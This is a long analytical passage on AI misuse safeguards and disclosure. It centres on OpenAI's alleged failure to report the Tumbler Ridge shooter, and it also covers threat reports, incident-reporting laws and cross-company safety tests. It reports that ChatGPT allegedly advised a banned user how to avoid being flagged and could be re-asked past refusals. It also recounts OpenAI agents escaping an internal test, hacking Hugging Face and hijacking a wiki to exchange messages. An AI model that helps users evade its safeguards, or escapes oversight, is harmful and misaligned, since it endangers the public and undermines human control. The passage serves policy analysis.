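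The amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI's leaders decided against a referral because it would have meant handing over chat logs that made ChatGPT look complicit, and they feared the liability and the effect on the company's value. This motive will be harder to prove than who recommended what, because leaders who sincerely applied a strict test could have made the same decision. But a company that reports a user for planning violence with its product also gives the police evidence about the product, so it has a conflict of interest whether or not that influenced anyone in this case.

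### The account that OpenAI missed

O'Leary acknowledged that Van Rootselaar had got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

According to Claims Journal's *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'* (2026), the amended complaint says she opened the second account in March 2024, more than a year before the ban. She allegedly turned to it about two days after losing the first and kept using it until the day of the attack. The September suits had said she registered a new account after the ban. A check on new sign-ups can't catch an account that already exists. To catch one, the company would have to search its existing users each time it bans someone for violence. In June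 2025 OpenAI either didn't search for her other accounts or failed to connect these two.

The company may have had other chances. The complaint alleges that she used the second account to tell ChatGPT that she had lost the first over violent content, and that the model advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. A mention of an earlier ban for violence is one of the easier things to look for in a conversation. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her and gave her practical help with a weapon, and that she could often get past a refusal by asking again.

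OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs have quoted the conversations selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company told the court that the shooter's chats contained over 1,800 refusals and more than 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that after a series of cautious answers in autumn 2025, she complained about the newer version and said she would use other AI tools. OpenAI also says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

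These figures are decent evidence that the model often refused, but only weak evidence that it did little harm, because a few answers can matter more than 1,800 refusals. The drop in use is less reassuring if she asked another company's model the same questions.

The 1,800 refusals were also a warning, because hardly anyone gets that many. The reported figure doesn't separate the two accounts, but if even a tenth of the refusals came on the second one, a simple alert for repeated refusals about violence would have flagged it to a reviewer. The reviewer would then have had a second chance to call the police, with much more evidence.

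### What "credible and imminent" rules out

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that in June 2025 it required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others before referring a case to the police. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes similar wording, "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", from a statement OpenAI published that August.

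The attack took place eight months after the review, so the reviewers may have been right that it wasn't imminent. But a test of imminence works badly for someone who fantasises and prepares for a year. It is better suited to an emergency, such as a man writing that he is in his car with a gun.

Banning a user makes it harder to judge whether a threat is imminent, because the company can no longer see whether a vague plan is becoming a definite one. If it hasn't told anyone else, nobody is watching for that. OpenAI was therefore waiting for evidence that its own ban was meant to cut off. A company that wants to apply a test of imminence should arguably either pass the case to someone who can watch the person or keep watching the account itself, which has obvious dangers.

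O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI has since loosened the test. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. The company says that under the new criteria it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

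O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before the letter, which would put it before the attack. Global News asked OpenAI when the changes took effect and got no answer. If the looser test was in force by the start of February, Van Rootselaar's account already met OpenAI's criteria for a report to the police, but nobody had checked the company's record of it against the new test. Rechecking old bans for violence whenever the criteria change would take fairly little work, since reviewers have already read the conversations once. The letter doesn't list this among the company's commitments.

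### Whether a call would have helped

British Columbia says in its lawsuit against OpenAI that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). The RCMP is Canada's national police force and also polices Tumbler Ridge.

The local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI knew that she was writing about shootings. Many people who never hurt anyone fit one of these descriptions, but far fewer fit both. Only the police could have combined the two sets of facts, because OpenAI had no way to look up a police record. Finding her would have been easy, since she had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Still, another visit might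 have changed nothing, and the attack came eight months after the ban, so no one can say confidently that a warning would have prevented it.

Besides OpenAI, a woman in Washington state may also have had a warning. American prosecutors have charged her with conspiracy, saying that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed not to call the police.

### How many harmless people a referral rule would reach

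Any rule for reporting users has to deal with the fact that very few people plan an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning serious violence. An automated system catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000. It flags 450 planners and about 50,000 harmless people, so the share of flagged users who are dangerous is

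$$\frac{450}{450 + 50{,}000} \approx 0.009$$

or just under 1%. The system is very accurate by ordinary standards, yet a company that sent every flag to the police would cause more than a hundred pointless visits for each useful one.

Human review makes a referral rule workable, and it is affordable. At half an hour per case, 14 full-time staff could read all the flagged conversations in a year. The table gives the results for three thresholds the reviewers might apply, using assumed referral rates. With a strict threshold, which requires a target and a date, they refer 20% of the planners they see and 0.1% of the harmless people. With a moderate threshold they refer 80% and 1%, and with a low one 95% and 5%.

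| Threshold | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Moderate | 360 | 500 | 42% |
| Low | 428 | 2,500 | 15% |

Relaxing the threshold from strict to moderate finds 270 more planners and sends the police to 450 more harmless people, fewer than two for each extra planner. Relaxing it from moderate to low finds only 68 more planners and sends the police to about 30 more harmless people for each one. So there can be a strong case for relaxing a very strict rule, but a much weaker one for relaxing it again. The first change would catch users like Van Rootselaar, who apparently alarmed some of the trained reviewers but named no date.

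Even the low threshold misses 72 planners, 50 of whom the automated system never flagged. Reviewers can't act on those 50, or on a second account that nobody has linked to the first.

The number of planners is the hardest figure to find out. If there were 50 instead of 500, the moderate threshold would refer 36 planners and 500 harmless people, and only about 7% of the police's visits would be to someone dangerous. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but these could be mostly planners or mostly harmless people. The company could help by publishing how many of its referrals the police considered justified.

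### The Florida cases

Investigators have also examined chatbot records after attacks that no company is known to have flagged beforehand. The best known of these attacks is the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI responded that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

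PBS reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning. OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged both men to seek help, and that it had cooperated with the police in both cases. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts* reports that the attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation connected with one of the shootings, which took place at a university. In a separate case in Tampa, prosecutors charging a man with two murders quoted his questions to ChatGPT about disposing of a body.

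OpenAI's defence that it couldn't have known is much more plausible in the university case than in Tumbler Ridge, where its own staff had read the messages. A court could accept that defence in the university case and still reject it in Tumbler Ridge. The Florida cases are a better test of whether the automated system flags the right people. A duty to report what reviewers find would not cover users whom no reviewer sees.

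### The legal argument

By September 2026, plaintiffs had filed 37 claims over Tumbler Ridge, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, and British Columbia then filed its own. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, gun laws and mental-health care. The province sued in California because OpenAI made the decision there.

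OpenAI also argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI is right that its position is different. A therapist is trained, chooses whether to take on each patient, and personally knows the few dozen they treat, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only through the text they write.

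The difference between OpenAI and a therapist is smaller than it looks here, because OpenAI employed specialists who had studied this user. But a therapist's duty, as OpenAI describes it, covers a serious threat against a "readily identifiable person", so someone who writes about shooting strangers may not trigger it. Plaintiffs who want the courts to treat OpenAI like a therapist may therefore need a broader duty than many therapists have.

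The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, restricts what providers may disclose about users' messages, but it allows them to inform the authorities in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. It does not require them to do so. OpenAI cited the act when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chat logs under seal, a request the judge mostly refused.

### For and against a duty to warn

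The argument for making such reports compulsory is that the company may be the only party that has read the messages, and calling the police takes little effort. If reporting is voluntary, the decision is left to a company with reasons to keep quiet, as the alleged motive in Tumbler Ridge illustrates. A legal duty would give it a stronger reason to report.

There is a precedent in child protection, where American law requires companies to report apparent child exploitation to the national clearinghouse, which reviews each report before forwarding it to the police, as *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* explains. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, hundreds of times the rate at which it refers users for threats of violence. However, an abusive image is usually evidence of a crime already committed,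 and software can match many such images against a list of known ones, whereas a violent story may show only that the user likes violent stories. The clearinghouse is the more useful part of the precedent, because specialists who received reports about violence from every AI company could compare them, notice the same person on two services, and dismiss weak reports before police visited anyone.

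The most obvious objection to a reporting duty is privacy. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and the duty requires the company to look for those things. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit causes a family.

A police visit can be fatal as well as distressing. OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) describes the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder who had become attached to a character that ChatGPT played. He threatened OpenAI's staff, and police later shot him during a violent episode, though OpenAI hadn't sent them. Many of the people companies would report under a referral rule are also mentally ill and distressed, and some own weapons, so sending armed officers puts them in danger. Sending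 a mental-health worker instead, where it is safe to do so, would reduce the harm from each mistaken referral and make a lower threshold easier to defend.

People who fear a police visit may also stop asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may talk to a chatbot because it feels safe, and a good answer might send them to a doctor. If they learn that the conversation could be reported to the police, they may tell no one. How often this would happen is unknown, but it could decide whether companies should report such conversations. OpenAI's practice partly reflects this worry. In 2025 it said it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. But self-harm cases are hard to separate from threats to others, because some attackers, like Van Rootselaar, also kill themselves.

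Futurism raises the possibility that a "swatter" could pretend to be someone else, type violent threats into a chatbot and get the company to send armed police to the victim's address. Reviewers can guard against this by checking the account's age and whether its earlier conversations fit the person, but a stolen account with years of real history would pass both checks.

If a company faces a lawsuit for every warning it fails to pass on but no penalty for a mistaken referral, it will report almost everyone its system flags. In the invented example, it would report 50,000 harmless people, and the police would soon stop reading the reports.

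### Rules at Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic both reserve the right to disclose user data to protect people, in broader terms than OpenAI's. Under its policy on government requests, Google may inform an agency if it reasonably believes that this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and the policy's examples include school shootings and suicide prevention. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose data when it considers this necessary to protect anyone's health or safety. Neither passage requires the harm to be imminent, and Google's covers suicide, which OpenAI's 2025 rule left out.

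A company with broad permission to share user data may still rarely do so. Google's passage is about answering requests from the authorities, and the main purpose of a privacy policy is to inform users what a company may do with their data. OpenAI's rule is narrower but more useful to outsiders, because it describes who reviews a case and what they look for. Outsiders can therefore compare the rule with what the company did, as the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases are now doing.

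A legal duty could be narrower than any of these policies. It might apply only when a company's own trained reviewers read the conversations and conclude that serious violence is likely, even if it is not imminent. That would avoid large numbers of automated reports, and it would cover the June 2025 decision if the lawsuits describe it correctly. The law could protect companies from lawsuits over referrals made in good faith. But a company could escape the duty by hiring fewer reviewers or discouraging them from recording their conclusions, so the law would also have to set a minimum standard for the review.

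## How safeguard failures become public

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, but the public didn't hear about it until February 2026, after she had killed eight people. Without the attack, the ban would probably have stayed secret, because no law required OpenAI to disclose it and outsiders had no way to discover it.

### How long the public waited

The table gives dates for twelve well-documented failures. A blank means that nobody has published the date, or that the published dates don't allow a calculation.

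| Failure | Found by | Began | Company knew | Public knew | Time to detect | Time to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen Azure keys (Storm-2139) | Microsoft | | July 2024 | by February 2025 | | up to 7 months |
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Anthropic | | June 2025 | August 2025 | | 2 months |
| Tumbler Ridge account | OpenAI | | June 2025 | February 2026 | | 8 months |
| GTG-1002 espionage | Anthropic | | September 2025 | November 2025 | | 2 months |
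| Missing biological filters | Anthropic | May 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 11 months | 4 months |
| Grok's sexualised images | Users of X | late December 2025 | December 28, 2025 | late December 2025 | days | none |
| Mexican government break-ins | Gambit Security | December 2025 | | February 2026 | | |
| Contractors' use of Mythos Preview | Outside tip | | April 2026 | April 2026 | several weeks | under a month |
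| Avian influenza research | Anthropic | | May 2026 | September 2026 | several weeks | 4 months |
| Fake dating apps | Anthropic | by April 2026 | | September 2026 | | |
| Missile work in Yemen | Anthropic | | | September 2026 | | |
| Attack plans in GAO's tests | GAO | spring 2026 | | November 2026 | | |

The median of the eight disclosure times is three months. The two shortest times are for failures that could become public without the company disclosing them. Grok posted its pictures in public, and the press reported outsiders' access to Mythos Preview four months before Anthropic published an account of what was apparently the same incident. The true median is probably longer, because the table can't include failures that are still secret.

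Eight of the twelve cases lack information on how long the misuse lasted before the company noticed. Companies could often provide this, since investigators who have linked accounts to an operation can usually look up the first harmful request.

### Threat reports since 2024

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hacking groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models, mostly for research, translation and small programming jobs. OpenAI says it was the first AI research lab to publish such reports.

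OpenAI then published larger collections of cases every few months, including in February, June and October 2025. In 2026 it moved towards smaller reports. The February 2026 report covered seven named operations, while the June, August and October reports each covered one or two. The August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), dealt only with the accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute. Smaller reports can make each case public sooner, but the June, August and October reports were all about influence operations, so they added nothing to public knowledge of hacking with ChatGPT.

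Google published AI threat reports in January and November 2025 and in February and May 2026, most recently about three months apart. A later report from the Google Threat Intelligence Group also covers misuse of other companies' tools. For its May report, Google drew on Gemini and the work of Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for clients. Google can therefore sometimes see both what an attacker asked a model and what happened on the victim's network.

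Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025, but did not publish another general one until September 2026. The September report covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the earliest cases may have gone unpublished for about nine months. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Choosing cases this way is sensible for a warning, but they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

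Microsoft doesn't appear to have a regular series about misuse of its own AI services. It has disclosed such misuse through lawsuits, and it publishes research on particular hacking techniques. In July 2026 it described a method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi, and two months later Anthropic revealed that Russian hackers had used Claude to run much of an operation based on this method. Microsoft's readers could already defend themselves against the technique, but until then they didn't know that an AI company's safeguards had also failed.

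### What threat reports contain

A typical OpenAI case describes who the users seemed to be, how they behaved, what they had the model produce and what effect it had. Details about the effect are often sparse. In February 2025 OpenAI described a group it called "Peer Review", which used ChatGPT to correct the code of a tool for monitoring protests in the West. The tool ran on Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, so OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had used the tool. OpenAI repeatedly acknowledged that judging the impact of such cases would require information from other companies.

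The most useful details for other defenders are indicators of compromise. While investigating accounts possibly linked to North Korea, OpenAI found web addresses from which the users planned to distribute malicious programs. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now reliably detect the programs. Critics faulted Anthropic's November 2025 report for including no indicators. The September 2026 report includes some and names seven malicious programs that the Russian group used.

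A more basic limitation of threat reports is that they consist of operations the company has stopped. Anthropic's September report describes every case in it this way. The format has no obvious place for a company to admit that it found an operation and failed to stop it. The company also chooses which cases to include and when to publish.

xAI doesn't appear to publish threat reports. Meta has long reported on scams and influence operations on its social networks, and its leads have helped OpenAI find several of them on ChatGPT, but it doesn't publish a comparable account of what people do with its own models. The leading Chinese developers don't appear to publish one either. Developers can't monitor downloaded copies of their open-weight models, but that doesn't excuse silence about the chat apps and developer interfaces that these companies also run.

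Companies also share some information privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers national security and public safety risks, such as biological weapons and advanced hacking, so it would do little about romance scams or deepfakes. The institute found few details of how companies use the agreement.

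### Risk reports

A company can use a risk report to disclose a failure that had no victims and left no trace outside the company. For example, outsiders had almost no chance of discovering the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. But these reports cover catastrophic risk, so they leave out most fraud, harassment and sexual abuse.

The company also decides when to tell the public. Anthropic closed the gap in April 2026 and disclosed it in August, in the next edition of its report. It presumably spent some of those four months reviewing transcripts and looking for similar gaps.

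California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these summaries to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably cover an honest oversight like the one in Anthropic's February risk report.

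### Researchers, journalists and governments

Security researchers usually start with the victim or the attacker's files. In the Mexican case, Gambit and Dragos used the files to reconstruct what Claude had done, command by command. They couldn't see whether Anthropic's monitoring had flagged any of it, so the date when Anthropic learned of the misuse is blank. Researchers decide when to publish, so an AI company may have to respond before it has finished its own investigation.

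Journalists can work faster. Within three weeks of Grok's mid-January restrictions, Reuters published tests showing that the restrictions were failing. Such tests can establish what a tool will do on a given day, but not how many people use it that way.

GAO's test took months, including 33 days between the date on its report and the report's release. By then, the companies said they had changed their models. Such a slow test mainly helps legislators, who need to know what kinds of failure to expect. GAO did not need the companies' cooperation, so they could not restrict what it tried.

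Regulators can obtain documents that no tester would see. Canada's privacy commissioner examined xAI's assessment of Grok, which showed that the company had considered the danger of deepfakes before launch and underestimated it.

### Tips, whistleblowers and court filings

A tip can stop misuse within hours without the public hearing about it. Anthropic contained the contractors' access to Mythos Preview 90 minutes after someone told it. Companies also send each other tips, as when Meta alerted OpenAI to accounts connected with a Cambodian scam. The company that receives a tip decides whether to publish anything.

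Employees can reveal decisions that outside tests cannot detect. For example, people familiar with the matter described a disagreement inside OpenAI about calling the Canadian police. But employees often see only part of a decision, and they may have their own reasons for talking.

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the law doesn't list the press. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its bill analysis *SB 53*, reports that one of these changes removed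 contractors. Contractors were the most likely to notice a missing filter on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

The protection also does little for someone who wants to report ordinary misuse. An OpenAI employee who thought the company should have reported a violent user to the police would have had trouble describing the case as a catastrophic risk. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 may go further. It will bar retaliation against employees who disclose violations of the law in good faith. Because it doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, METR (2026) thinks it may protect disclosures to the press.

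Lawsuits can force a company to disclose records it would rather keep private, as they did with Van Rootselaar's chat logs, though the plaintiffs choose what to quote. The judge and the parties control the pace, which can be slow, and a settlement may keep the remaining records private. Lawsuits also require someone with a grievance and a lawyer, so a failure that hurt nobody will rarely reach a court.

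### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

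Very little misuse counts as a critical safety incident. The definition includes tampering with or stealing a model's files, or losing control of a model, if this leads to death or injury. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Other incidents count only if they cause harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

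None of the twelve failures in the table appears to qualify as a reportable incident under SB 53. People directed the extortion of the 17 organisations. The number of deaths in Tumbler Ridge was far below the threshold, and the attack involved no weapon of mass destruction. The missing biological filters caused no known harm. The 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that meet the definition, so it wouldn't have required OpenAI to call the police about Van Rootselaar. Even a company that caught someone using its model to make a biological weapon would apparently have nothing to report until the weapon hurt people.

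Legislators chose this narrow scope. According to the committee's analysis, they limited some categories to cases of actual harm to meet opponents' concerns, and they dropped a requirement for independent audits. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, defines incidents much more broadly, including events that could have caused harm. Eleven months without a biological filter would fit that definition. A regulator that hears about such near misses can warn other companies before anyone gets hurt.

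The public doesn't see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to legislators, the governor, the federal government or other agencies. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official entry for these summaries, lists none so far.

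The public therefore can't tell what companies have filed. At a hearing in August 2026, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local. A summary that recorded no incidents wouldn't show whether companies were complying, because they might have ignored the law or had no incidents that met its threshold.

The hearing concerned a case of misbehaviour, in which OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A state official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily and later asked California to strengthen the law, SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If an AI system can hack another company without triggering the duty to report, a criminal who uses one to do the same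 is even less likely to trigger it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) also concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so companies have filed nothing under it. It covers the same risks as SB 53, and companies won't have to report ordinary misuse under it either. Reports will go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. METR describes the law as otherwise quite similar to California's, so the public probably won't see these reports.

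The main improvement is that companies will have to report faster, within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that this period starts once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the company can't put off the deadline by continuing to investigate. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 campaign. If such a campaign met the definition of an incident, Anthropic could finish that work before reporting to California, but would have to report to New York within three days.

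### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The European rules cover more kinds of harm. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to harms including a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

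A single death meets the definition, even if its link to the model is indirect, so misuse can plausibly count. Grok's sexualised images of real people are probably the best candidate among the failures in the table, because they could involve breaches of fundamental rights. A company might reply that there was no malfunction or "incident" if the model did what its user asked. Regulators have not publicly settled this question, which matters a great deal for misuse. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Most influence operations and small scams would fall outside the definition in any case.

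A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Companies that have signed its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other serious harms. They must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyse the root cause and describe any corrective measures. Such an analysis would fill many of the gaps in threat reports, but companies send it to the AI Office, and the public has no automatic right to read it.

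Companies have had to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file.

No company is publicly known to have filed an EU incident report about misuse, but OpenAI has filed one about misbehaviour by its own agents. It reported that they had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the incident happened in the spring and the Commission confirmed the filing in September. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI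 met its deadline. The AI Office is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents, and lawyers dispute how far the EU AI Act reaches, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

### Evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators could reduce the public's dependence on what companies choose to disclose. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

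It is unclear whether either arrangement covers misuse safeguards. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report covered the section on misalignment, and OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope. All four organisations are known mainly for studying what models can do and why they behave as they do, which is different from checking whether a ban works or a filter runs on every access route.

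The agreed scope of an outside investigation can leave out the most important questions. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could still report in detail what the agents did, but readers learned little about why OpenAI hadn't stopped the agents.

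Unlike any outsider, an insider with a broader scope could test every route to a model, including those contractors use, and read a sample of flagged accounts to see how long staff took to act. For misuse, regular access of this kind might be more useful than a detailed review after each incident, because it could reveal failures that have no victim to report them.

### Whether disclosure teaches attackers

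Companies and regulators have a reason to withhold some details. A description of a working jailbreak helps anyone who wants to use it, and offenders can learn from an account of an investigation what to avoid. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had linked DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods, and a reseller who reads that can start using separate cards.

Successful methods may spread as well. In November 2025, Anthropic described how GTG-1002 had used Claude to automate its attacks. By September 2026, the same method had spread to every class of hacker the company investigated. The timing is weak evidence that the report caused the spread. Anthropic notes that free software such as PentAGI reproduces much of the method, and attackers had good reason to automate their work without reading about GTG-1002.

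Secrecy also has drawbacks. Other companies can't look for a threat actor they haven't heard of, and victims may not know to change their passwords. Customers and legislators can't judge a safeguard whose failures they never learn about. Security vendors now block the suspected North Korean programs because OpenAI shared what it had found.

A company can immediately tell victims, competitors and the authorities what they need to know, then publish after it has fixed the flaw. Software companies already do this with security flaws, often under a deadline of about 90 days to prevent indefinite delay. By that standard, the two months Anthropic took to publish its report on GTG-1002 were reasonable.

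The objection is much weaker once a company has closed the gap. After April 2026, nobody could exploit the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms, though the news might have led people to look for similar gaps at other companies. Privately warning those companies would have removed most of that risk within weeks.

Much of the information missing from the table would be of little use to an attacker. A company can say when misuse began, when staff first saw a warning, and when they acted on it, without revealing how the attacker got in or how investigators discovered the misuse.

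## Comparing the companies' records

A reader who wants to know which company prevents misuse best might start by counting the cases in each one's threat reports. That would be a mistake. Misuse appears in a threat report only if the company detected it and then chose to disclose it, so

$$\text{published cases} = \text{misuse} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share disclosed}$$

In a hypothetical comparison, one company has 1,000 cases of misuse, detects 50% of them and discloses 20% of those it detects. The other has 5,000 cases, detects 10% and discloses 2% of those.

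$$1{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 100$$

$$5{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 10$$

The first company looks ten times worse, although it has a fifth as much misuse as the second and misses 500 cases to the second's 4,500. Estimating actual misuse from published cases requires knowing both the share of misuse a company detects and the share of detected cases it publishes. A company could reveal the share it publishes by reporting how many operations it stopped as well as how many it described. It can't know the share it detects, because it has no list of what it missed. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about whose models people misuse more from the fact that Anthropic publishes many cases and xAI apparently publishes none.

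Testers can avoid this problem by sending the same harmful requests to several companies' models. GAO's tests can't be used to compare companies because GAO didn't say which platform produced which result, but others have published results by company.

### The same harmful requests, several chatbots

In November and December 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, working with CNN, tested ten popular chatbots, not including Grok. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI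 refused more often than not, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four chatbots in May and June 2026 with long conversations about the kinds of harm that Canada's online safety law addresses. About a third of the attacks got the chatbot to produce harmful content or help with it. When they put the same request to all four, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between.

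Claude did best in both exercises. The two groups of testers used different methods, so this is decent evidence that Claude is harder to talk into helping. Meta's results are harder to reconcile. Meta may have improved its chatbot in the six months between the exercises, or the chatbot may block some kinds of request and not others.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, includes results from more technical tests. HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines harmful requests with a test for social bias and scores models from 0 to 1. The other two come from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. One uses hazardous expert-level questions about viruses, and the other attacks AI agents with malicious requests and hidden instructions. Lower scores are better on both, so the virology figure is presumably the percentage of questions that a model didn't refuse.

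| Company | Model | HELM Safety (higher is better) | Virology (lower is better) | Attacks on agents (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 42.3 | 44.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 84.0 | 41.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 99.5 | 68.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 43.9 | 90.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 99.5 | not tested |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 98.4 | 75.8 |
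| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 0.67 | 100 | 90.9 |

The institute had no results for Meta. The available results support only a rough ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI do well on most measures and Mistral does badly on all of them, but the order of the companies in between depends on the test. Qwen has the best HELM score but apparently answers nearly every hazardous virology question. Grok scores close to Claude on virology but near the bottom on attacks against agents.

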